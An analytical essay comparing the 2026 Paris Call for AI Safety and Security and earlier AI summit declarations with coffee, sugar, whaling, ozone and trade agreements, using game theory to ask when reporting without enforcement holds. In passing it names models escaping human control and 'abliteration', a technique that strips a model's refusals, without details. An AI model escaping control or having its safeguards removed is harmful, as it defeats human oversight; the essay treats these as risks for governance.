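# International AI agreements that require reporting but agree no means of control

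## Reporting, verification, control and enforcement

Since 2023, governments and technology companies have concluded a series of international agreements on artificial intelligence. Under several of them, participants are mainly asked to share test results, describe a system's known risks and give warning after a serious incident. These agreements contain no agreed means of limiting what a country or company may build or release. There are only about three years of evidence from AI on whether such agreements last or change behaviour. Agreements between governments on raw materials, weapons and the climate provide a much longer record, and a number of them lost their limits over time or never had any.

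The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that a group of governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a recent example of an AI agreement that requires reporting but sets no means of control. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in standard formats and to gather them in a public repository. They did not agree on any consequence if a model does badly. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions.

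The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, by comparison, set yearly and quarterly export quotas for each exporting member. Every shipment between members had to carry a certificate showing where the coffee came from, and importing members promised to turn away members' coffee that arrived without one. A country that exceeded its quota lost the same amount from a later quota. The second time it lost double, and after a third breach the other members could expel it. These details come from *The International Coffee Agreement* (1963) by Bilder, a State Department lawyer who chaired the legal drafting group at the conference that wrote the treaty.

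An agreement can have penalties without follow-up, or follow-up without penalties. People usually compare agreements by saying that one has teeth and another does not, which doesn't separate the two. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth and added that nobody would be there to do the follow-up. This section therefore distinguishes reporting, verification, control and enforcement.

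A reporting goal is a promise to supply information, such as statistics, test results or incident notices, to other members or to the public. Verification means checking a member's report against evidence that the member does not control. A control lever is an agreed means of changing what members do, such as a quota, a capability limit or a licence. Enforcement means imposing an agreed penalty on a member that breaks the rules.

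Coffee alone provides examples of most combinations of reporting, verification, control and enforcement. In 1958, over twenty producing and consuming countries formed the Coffee Study Group, which gathered facts and published a ten-volume study of the industry but had no power to hold coffee off the market. The short-term coffee agreement of 1959 set export quotas but had hardly any means of verifying them. The importing countries had not joined, so nobody at the receiving end was required to count shipments. Some members exceeded their quotas, and others could not easily prove it, partly because the members had never settled which exports counted.

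An agreement can also provide for verification without any means of control. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the companies that signed the Paris Call agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. An outside tester might show that a company's published account was wrong, but the company would still be free to release the model. An agreement can also enforce duties unrelated to anyone's output. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, a member that had not paid its full contribution to the budget within six months automatically lost its vote. A body that only collected figures could adopt the same rule.

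A treaty can be strict on one subject and loose on another. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set precise rules for exports, but the underlying problem was how much coffee countries grew. On production, the members' council only recommended goals, and each government chose its own policies. A government with no real programme for controlling production could at worst lose quota increases it would otherwise have received.

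Whether an agreement is legally binding is a separate question from whether it provides for reporting, verification, control or enforcement. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on technology governance, observes that non-binding instruments have no built-in consequences for non-compliance, which makes it easier to attract participants. But binding instruments may have none either. A treaty can oblige governments under international law to submit a form each year without specifying what happens if they don't.

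The coffee agreement came into force before its largest buyer had any duty to check imports. It took effect provisionally on 1 July 1963, with 26 exporting and 12 importing countries by the count in the United Nations text. One of the importers was the United States, which took half the world's coffee imports. In a note attached to its notification, it stated that until Congress passed the necessary law, it assumed none of the obligations that depended on that law. Those included the American share of the policing, which was to demand certificates and limit coffee from non-members. The Senate Finance Committee later reported favourably on a bill to supply the missing powers.

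Other texts, at the opposite extreme, have no legal force. In autumn 2026 President Trump announced a one-page safety accord with the heads of six AI and technology companies and called it "morally binding", a phrase that drew some mockery, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Parties may still comply with a text that has no legal force. The literature review *International AI Institutions* notes that informal norms are harder to enforce than law but can still be influential and attract support.

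### How a commodity agreement works

Much of the longer record comes from commodity agreements, which are treaties among countries that export a raw material, and usually countries that import it, to steady its price or supply. The World Bank's *New shocks, old tools* counts nearly thirty in the twentieth century, for goods including copper, wool, sugar and cocoa.

Coffee illustrates why anyone wanted them. A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear and then bears for twenty-five to forty. Most of the grower's cost is in the land and the planting, so once the trees are established the grower picks the crop almost regardless of price. When prices are high, growers plant many more trees, but the extra coffee arrives years later, when it may no longer have buyers. Between 1954 and 1962 the average wholesale price fell from about 79 cents a pound to under 35. For the 1962–63 season, Bilder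 gives estimates of 53 million bags available for export and demand for only about 46 million.

An export quota, the most that a member may export in a period under an agreement, attacks the problem by keeping the excess off the market. In the 1962 agreement each exporter had a "basic" quota, which fixed its share of the trade. Before each season the council estimated how much coffee the world would import, and how much of that non-members would supply. The remainder was what members could sell, and each received the same percentage of its basic quota. As Bilder expected the council to do the sum:

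annual quota = basic quota × (expected world imports − expected non-member exports) ÷ total of all basic quotas

For the first season, the treaty limited exports to 99 percent of basic quotas. Colombia, with a basic quota of about 6.01 million bags, could export about 5.95 million, in quarterly portions of roughly 1.49 million so that the harvest did not reach the market all at once. The agreement instructed the council to run the quotas so that prices in general stayed at or above their 1962 level, but it named no target price.

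A buffer stock, which is a jointly financed store of a commodity, acts on the price more directly. The members agree on a floor and a ceiling price. When the market price falls to the floor, the manager of the stock buys, and the extra demand holds the price up. When the price reaches the ceiling, the manager sells. Tin was the standard case. The manager can no longer defend the floor once the money runs out, or the ceiling once the metal runs out.

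Wheat exporters and importers used a third method, a contract that set a maximum and a minimum price. Exporters agreed to sell specified amounts to importing members at no more than the maximum, even in a boom, and importers agreed to buy specified amounts at no less than the minimum, even in a slump. Neither side had to limit production or pay to store wheat.

Before the Second World War, agreements to keep coffee expensive typically included only producers. Exporters and importers began negotiating them together after the war. The failure of 1959 shows why exporters wanted importers to join. A government that secretly exports more than its quota has good reason to misreport its exports, but the importing country can count the coffee when it arrives. Importing members of the 1962 agreement periodically reported these arrivals, and the organisation could compare the reports with the exporters'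 quotas, which is verification in the sense defined above.

When members held back their coffee, non-members could sell more of their own at the higher price. So if members accounted for less than 95 per cent of world exports, importing members were also to limit their purchases from non-members to the average of the three years before the treaty.

The importers' reasons for joining are less obvious. The agreement protected them from harm, but that alone gave them little reason to join. Exporters and importers each had 1,000 votes as a group, major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast on both sides, and members could call a special meeting to loosen the quotas if the price jumped suddenly. Bilder acknowledges that importing countries received little in return beyond the prospect of more stable governments and economies in coffee-growing countries. In the Senate, supporters of ratification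 argued largely from relations with Latin America. Verification therefore relied on help from importers whose motive was foreign policy, which had little to do with coffee and could fade.

### Agreements that lost a lever and agreements that never had one

Lawyers and diplomats use the term "economic clauses" for the articles of a commodity agreement that contain its controls, as distinct from those on statistics, meetings and staff. The distinction matters because the two parts can expire at different times. The International Sugar Agreement of 1958 was to run for five years, but its quotas covered only the first three. In 1961 the members met to set new quotas and failed. The treaty stayed legally in force until 1963, but for most practical purposes it had nothing to operate. The drafters of the coffee agreement took note and provided that old basic quotas would continue if members could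 not agree on new ones.

An organisation in that condition may become a statistics-only body, an intergovernmental organisation that collects data and hosts meetings but has no means of control. The coffee agreement of 1976 provided for such periods. Its text in the Tractatenblad (1976), the Dutch treaty series, calls certificates of origin "a vital source of information" and makes exporting members responsible for their proper use while quotas are suspended. During a suspension, the certificates were used to describe the market instead of to police a limit, and the members responsible for them were the ones whose trade they recorded. The series of treaties continues, and the preamble of the latest, reproduced in the UK government's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), stresses collaboration along the whole chain from farm to cup.

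The AI accords never had a means of control to lose. Neither did the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science and, by its own motto, never prescribes policy. It would be careless to treat them as equivalent to the commodity bodies that once ran quotas. A body that once ran quotas inherits an office, a budget formula and officials in each capital who are used to filling in the forms, and its members began reporting when their export earnings depended on the figures. A new accord has to build the habit without that incentive. The commodity bodies that still collect statistics are also the survivors of a larger group, most of which collapsed, so their endurance is weak evidence that a new accord will last.

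Agreements that begin with reporting can also lead to controls. The Coffee Study Group began with information and within four years had prepared the ground for a treaty with quotas. Bilder thought it fairly typical for countries to talk and study for a long while, and for officials to get to know one another, before a real agreement becomes possible. Some people hope for the same with AI. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Even this institution would not provide a means of control unless the governments it convened were bound by agreement to act.

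### Survival, participation and effect

Asking whether such an agreement "works" combines three separate questions: whether the agreement still exists (survival), whether its members still report (participation), and whether it changes behaviour (effect).

Survival is the easiest sign of an agreement's success to establish, and the least informative. The sugar agreement survived from 1961 to 1963 without its central provisions. A declaration with no expiry date and no budget survives almost by default, because its signatories never have to decide whether to continue it. Participation takes more effort, since somebody has to compile the report and send it. But a government can report punctually on what it was going to do anyway, and a company can publish test results it had already prepared for its customers.

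An agreement can also have an effect and then end, so judging agreements by how long they last would wrongly count some as failures. In 1940 the United States and fourteen Latin American countries divided up the American coffee market after the war had closed European ports to the growers. Bilder credits that agreement with a substantial rise in coffee prices. The quotas ended in 1945 and the agreement expired in 1948. The World Bank also counts some agreements that ended after achieving limited aims, though a larger number collapsed.

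Effect is the hardest of the three to show because it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Other things besides the quotas affected wartime coffee prices. Compliance with a rule doesn't prove that the rule had an effect either. The 1959 coffee quotas were so generous relative to likely world consumption that a country could stay within its limit and barely change its exports. Evidence that an AI accord had an effect would be a test that a developer would otherwise have skipped, or a model that it would otherwise have released sooner. Developers could fill a repository with published results even if the accord had caused no such test or delay.

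An agreement can become harder to sustain because it is effective. When a commodity agreement did raise prices, the World Bank observes, it encouraged production outside the agreement, tempted members to break their quotas and led consumers to look for substitutes. These pressures eventually brought down many of the schemes, including those for coffee, rubber and tin. An accord that requires only reports creates much less of this strain because its members have to do so little, so it may well outlast a quota treaty while changing far less.

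## When information alone is enough to hold an agreement together

Information alone can hold an agreement together when nobody gains by breaking it. When members do gain by breaking it, information helps only if it is true and the other members can respond to it. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have a simple model of each situation.

### Coordination problems

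In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do. Suppose two governments must each choose a format, A or B, for companies' published AI safety test results. If both choose the same format, companies prepare one set of documents, researchers can compare the results, and each government gets a benefit of 2. If they choose different formats, neither gets anything. In each cell below, the first number is the first government's payoff.

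| | Second government chooses A | Second government chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First government chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First government chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once the two governments have agreed on format A, one that switches to B by itself sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Breaking the agreement is already a loss, so a sanction would add nothing. Each government only needs to know which format the other will use, and an announcement is enough for that. The announcement is believable because a government that promised A and then used B would only hurt itself.

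The two governments may still disagree about which format to adopt. If the first already uses A, it might get a payoff of 3 when both choose A and only 2 when both choose B. It would then bargain hard for A, but if both settled on B, it would get 2 by staying and 0 by leaving.

A promise to report in a common format is mostly a coordination problem, but a promise to report bad news usually isn't. A company that discloses a dangerous fault in its model may lose customers, so it does best if its competitors disclose their faults and it keeps quiet about its own. An agreement can contain both kinds of promise, and members may keep the easy ones while neglecting the rest.

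### Restraint problems and the delay before discovery

In a restraint problem, each party gains by breaking a limit that it wants the others to keep. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have agreed to limit their fishing. If both keep the limit, each gets a reward R = 3. If one breaks the limit while the other keeps it, the cheater gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. If both break it, each gets P = 1.

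| | Second country keeps the limit | Second country overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First country keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First country overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first country does better by overfishing, no matter what the second does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second limits its catch, and 1 instead of 0 if the second overfishes. The second country faces the same choice, so if they meet only once, both overfish and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Promises don't help, because a country that planned to cheat would make the same promise as one that didn't.

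If the countries fish side by side year after year, each has future catches at stake. Let δ be the weight a country puts on the next period relative to the present one. A δ of 0.95 corresponds roughly to an interest rate of 5 percent. A government that expects to lose office soon may have a much lower δ.

Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for k periods, after which the other country abandons the limit for good. A country that always keeps the limit gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A country that cheats gets T for k periods and P from then on:

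T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + Pδ^k/(1−δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k. Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is (5−3)/(5−1), or 0.5.

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A country with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 would keep the limit if the other country could discover cheating within three periods, but would break it if discovery took four. Information can hold an agreement together by shortening the time to discovery (k), even though it changes none of the payoffs.

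Dai observes that one model has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this model, institutions supply information about compliance, and members use it to reciprocate good or bad treatment and to judge each other's reputations. Dai adds that scholars had made little effort to specify how institutions provide the information.

That gap matters because under many agreements each member reports on itself. A cheater that files a false report does not shorten k. A true report also has no effect if the other members don't change their behavior in response. The cheater then gets 5 in every period, as if k were infinite, and no δ below 1 is high enough to make restraint the better choice.

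The model also assumes that the victim doesn't notice its losses during the k periods, whereas real countries often notice the harm but can't prove who caused it. It has only two players, so abandoning the limit hurts only the cheater and the country that abandons it. In an agreement with many members, abandoning the limit also harms those that kept their word, which makes them reluctant to do it.

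### Soviet whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which fifteen countries signed in 1946, dealt with a restraint problem. Whaling countries would all have been better off in the long run if the whales survived, but each could earn more next season by killing more than the rules allowed. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which set catch limits, minimum lengths and closed seasons. Members had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. Until 1972 no independent inspector checked those reports.

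The Soviet Union belonged to the convention and filed its reports for decades. From 1948 it also ran a secret campaign of illegal whaling. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left nearly 179,000 of them, a third, out of the reports. These are some of their figures:

| Species and region | Soviet report | Reconstructed catch |
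|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sei, Antarctic | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Bryde's, North Pacific | 3,517 | 3,466 |

The true figures survived because Soviet scientists and inspectors aboard the ships had recorded them in secret reports. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell used these reports to reconstruct the catch record in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013). The secret documents sometimes disagreed. For one fleet's 1967 season, the production report omitted 132 right whales that the scientists and inspectors had listed. In such cases, the researchers trusted the scientists and inspectors. They estimated the sperm whale catch for a few years in which no true figures survive.

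Soviet whaling fleets reported more fin whales than they had killed, partly to hide the protected whales they were processing. These inflated figures offset unreported catches, so comparing totals understates the falsification. In the North Pacific, the Soviet Union reported close to nine-tenths of its total catch, yet Ivashchenko and colleagues found false figures for eight of the twelve species. The reports were accurate for the other four, including minke and Bryde's whales, presumably because the fleets had less to hide about those species.

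The false reports also misled the IWC into a harmful decision. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported many males instead. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch the smaller females, which the fleets had already severely depleted.

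Other members did suspect cheating. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials reasoned that the Soviet delegation might be voting for tight limits because it didn't intend to keep them. In the early 1960s, humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand became so scarce that shore whaling stations had to close. Scientists advising the commission found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out of their analysis.

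Nobody at the IWC formally accused the Soviet Union of illegal whaling. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, members feared that it would leave, and the convention had no procedure for reporting another member's violations. Members apparently didn't realize how large the illegal catch was, and proof might have led them to act. But even for what they did know, they had no response they were willing to use.

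Norway first proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954. The Soviet delegation, often with Japan's help, delayed the scheme for years. At first it objected that some whaling countries were outside the convention, and later it insisted on settling national shares of the catch. A secret Soviet report from 1961 predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch completely under inspection, and cited an estimate that 60 percent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules.

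Observers finally went aboard whaling ships in 1972, with the Soviet Union and Japan placing observers on each other's ships. Large-scale illegal Soviet catches then stopped, though some fleets kept falsifying data for a few more years. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and let them pass, at a time when the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out in *What's the catch?* (2015) that a single inspector could not be on deck 24 hours a day.

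Japan's figures also changed sharply. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) examined the lengths of female sperm whales caught in the Southern Hemisphere. From 1960 to 1971, Japan reported that 5,686 of 5,799, or 98.1 percent, had reached the legal minimum of 11.6 metres. In the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters, the share was 2.8 percent. From 1972 to 1979, Japan's reported share fell to 152 of 1,665, or 9.1 percent.

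This is very good evidence that the earlier Japanese lengths were false. It is weaker evidence of the observers' effect, because the IWC lowered the minimum length in the same year, so whalers no longer had any reason to record shorter whales as 11.6 metres long. The Soviet change is harder to explain without the observers. In 1971–72, the last Antarctic season before observers, the Soviet fleets still caught more than twice their quota.

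### Do states need the threat of a penalty?

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) says in a footnote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with its quotas, and it attributes the collapse of the whale population to quotas that were too high. The quotas were too high, but the Soviet Union had also misreported its catches, a fraud that became public a year later. Anyone who judged compliance from the members' own reports would have made the same mistake.

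Chayes and Chayes argue mainly that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments generally sign treaties that suit them, and once a rule exists, officials follow it out of routine and a sense of obligation. Weighing the pros and cons of every promise again would also take too much time. When a country falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time it takes to change an economy.

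Reporting under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this account well. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of the chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, most of which couldn't produce the figures without technical help, so threatening them would have been pointless.

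Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They also emphasise "jawboning", in which other members keep asking a suspected offender to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and has to choose between obeying the rule and openly defying it. Their example is a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which stood far from the border although a 1972 treaty on missile defence required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. But the United States had also made progress on future arms agreements conditional on resolving the issue, so the pressure was not only verbal.

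Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that governments rarely use penalties, but deny that this shows penalties to be unnecessary. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut back on orchestra rehearsals. At concerts, she counts about equally few mistakes in her district and in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they tend to avoid ones they expect members to break.

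On this view, the key factor is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. In a restraint problem, a deeper agreement offers more to everyone but makes cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent and have a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. To support a 5 percent cut, each must be ready to punish a violation for two periods. Even the threat of endless punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

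The formula for delayed discovery gives a similar result. Suppose a more ambitious fishing agreement raises the reward R from 3 to 4 and the temptation T from 5 to 9, while P stays at 1. The right-hand side of the formula rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If discovery takes four periods, a country's δ must now be at least 0.89 instead of 0.84. Information good enough to sustain the modest agreement may therefore be too slow to sustain the more ambitious one.

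Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, but officials could hardly measure what a captain released at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments adopted a rule requiring separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied even though the tanks were expensive. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that shipping authorities could easily monitor the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Since the new system included both inspection and detention, its success doesn't show which mattered more. Inspection alone might not have persuaded many owners to comply with such an expensive rule.

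Whaling also offers evidence for both sides. The Soviet Union reported only 4 of the 3,368 southern right whales it caught, and neither vague wording nor a lack of staff explains the gap. Its planners set high production targets, and whalers who met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salaries. This was deliberate cheating for gain, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Yet the observers introduced in 1972 seem to have ended most of it, even though the IWC had no effective penalties of its own, which supports Chayes and Chayes on transparency. Downs and colleagues could answer that the observers worked because Soviet officials feared how other governments would react if they were caught.

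Chayes and Chayes could best reply that a shallow treaty can be strengthened later. The ozone treaty of 1985 required little more than cooperating on research and exchanging information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase them out completely. If governments had held out for strict limits and penalties in 1985, they might have ended up with no treaty to strengthen. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the 1987 protocol mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, but this doesn't account for the stricter phase-out agreed in 1990.

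Downs and colleagues can point to trade, where governments strengthened enforcement as their agreements grew more demanding. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. It's hard to see why governments would have accepted that loss of control if discussion and help had been enough.

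Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. An agreement can therefore become easier to keep for reasons unrelated to its design. High compliance is consistent with all of these explanations, so settling the dispute requires an estimate of what members would have done without the agreement. Researchers have tried to estimate this with statistical comparisons and laboratory experiments.

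## The Paris Call of November 2026 and the declarations around it

The Paris Call includes some promises that its signatories would probably keep without any agreement, and others that could slow them down or lose them customers. President Emmanuel Macron of France launched it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting of about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The full English text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Call's three commitments cover evaluating models, dividing responsibility for them and sharing information about incidents.

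### What the signatories promised

Under the first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should concentrate on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories set no deadline and created no body to write the framework. They mentioned a possible role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing institutes already compare methods.

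The most concrete reporting goal in the declaration is the promise to publish non-sensitive findings in a shared repository. Global News suggested that a standard format would help people see past the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own models. Choosing a format is mostly a coordination problem, so this part could work without sanctions. However, the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive". If a test shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the developer has a legitimate reason to withhold the result, and governments may prefer that it does, so the public could end up seeing only the reassuring results.

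In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. ABC Color, summarising the French presidency's communiqué, described this as a promise to inform the public, but the declaration itself doesn't specify a recipient. A company that told only its own government might reasonably claim to have kept its promise. The commitment also gives developers a slight incentive not to test for particular dangers, because it covers only known risks.

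Outside testing comes with more conditions. Developers are to support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Read literally, this wording lets a developer keep the promise by carrying on as before, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call a shallow commitment.

Developers also promised to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond reporting, because a company without such a mechanism would have to build one. But the signatories didn't agree on when anyone must use it, so the promise isn't a control lever in the sense used here. It also covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people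 can run copies that the company can't switch off. Developers acknowledged the related danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but didn't promise any specific response.

The declaration comes closest to enforcement in its clause on national authorities. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Companies already have to obey binding standards, and no government promised to write standards where none exist. The clause would matter most where a government has recognised a standard without making it law, since a regulator could then remind a company that it had signed.

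Governments, for their part, recognised the need for laws that settle who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. They also committed to offering confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could be among the more useful commitments, because employees who can safely contradict their company's account give governments a way to verify it that a published report can't. In the whaling case, the true catches came to light because scientists and inspectors aboard the Soviet ships had kept their own records.

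In the third commitment, on incidents, the signatories declared themselves committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. In the more detailed passage that follows, they only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They did not say what makes an incident serious, how many hours or days count as timely, or which office should receive the warning.

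| Promise | Who acts | Who receives the information | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Policymakers, researchers, developers | Nobody specified | Who writes it |
| Publication of findings | All signatories | The public, through a repository | Which findings are sensitive, who runs the repository |
| Disclosure of capabilities and risks | Developers | Nobody specified | How much detail, and whether they must look for risks |
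| Independent evaluation | Developers | Qualified evaluators | When it is appropriate |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | No report required | When to use them |
| Incident alerts | Companies and governments | Each other | What counts as serious, how fast to report |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | Offices still to be chosen | What protection the law will give |

None of these promises has a date, and the declaration contains no common risk limits, secretariat, budget or sanctions. The lack of a secretariat may hurt participation most, because nobody is responsible for noticing when a report is late.

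### Who signed

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

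The Dutch list probably shows who attended, because its nine governments are France and the eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. That article separately names the same six signatories as the Canadian page. Japan certainly didn't sign. Its chief cabinet secretary told reporters the next day that the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the call but doesn't mention a signature. Sierra Leone's position is less clear. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas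 de IA* (2026) still counted six countries on 2 December, so the best count for now is six governments and ten companies.

The published texts also differ. The Dutch version and the French presidency's own copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), list verification in the introduction among the areas that need urgent results. The Canadian version omits the word. The difference probably means little, since it doesn't affect any commitment. But treaties normally have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the authoritative text and the list of parties. Without a reliable list, nobody can calculate what share of the members is reporting.

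The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, although Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. dpa-AFX noted that no European Union officials were on the list of participants, although the EU sets common rules for its members in many areas.

These absences weaken the clause on national authorities. Of the ten companies, only Cohere and Mistral have their headquarters in a country whose government signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American. Regulators in Canada or France can set conditions on what those companies sell there, but they have much less say over how a laboratory in California trains a model or uses it internally.

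### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments had been issuing declarations of this kind for three years. The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and Canada were among the countries that called there for closer cooperation on AI's risks, The Logic reported, and nearly thirty governments agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor progress in the field. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged there was no consensus on how, when or even whether the dangers would materialise. Governments that disagreed so much about the dangers could hardly have agreed on a limit, and it was sensible to begin by studying the dangers together.

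At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made safety commitments of their own. The third, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its title. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", meaning the adoption of AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, is harsher, reporting that participating organisations had to hold talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

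The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) dealt largely with widening access to AI and serving the public interest. The list of signatories distributed by CNW (2025) includes China, India and Japan. The signatories looked forward to follow-up meetings, including a conference in Kigali and a forum on AI ethics in Thailand.

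The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris AI summit declaration. CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* quoted a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as saying that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Britain also complained that the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Britain thus gave vagueness as a reason to refuse, although people often assume that a vaguer text will attract more governments. It may also have had reasons that it preferred not to mention.

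The series continued in New Delhi in February 2026, where AI companies offered to share aggregated statistics on how people use their models. Usage figures are among the easier things to report because they rarely embarrass a company and may even help advertise its product. A company's continued reporting on usage would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would report a dangerous fault.

The Paris Call's signatories cited some of this earlier work, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process, a G7 framework under which companies report on their safety practices. They did not commit to checking whether anyone had kept the earlier promises. A series of summits can continue like this for a long time, because each host wants a declaration and each declaration gives the participants something to announce, even if the last one had no effect.

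### Demands for mandatory rules

Seven weeks before the Paris Call, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a shorter and stricter text. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders wanted companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents and to explore a new international institution.

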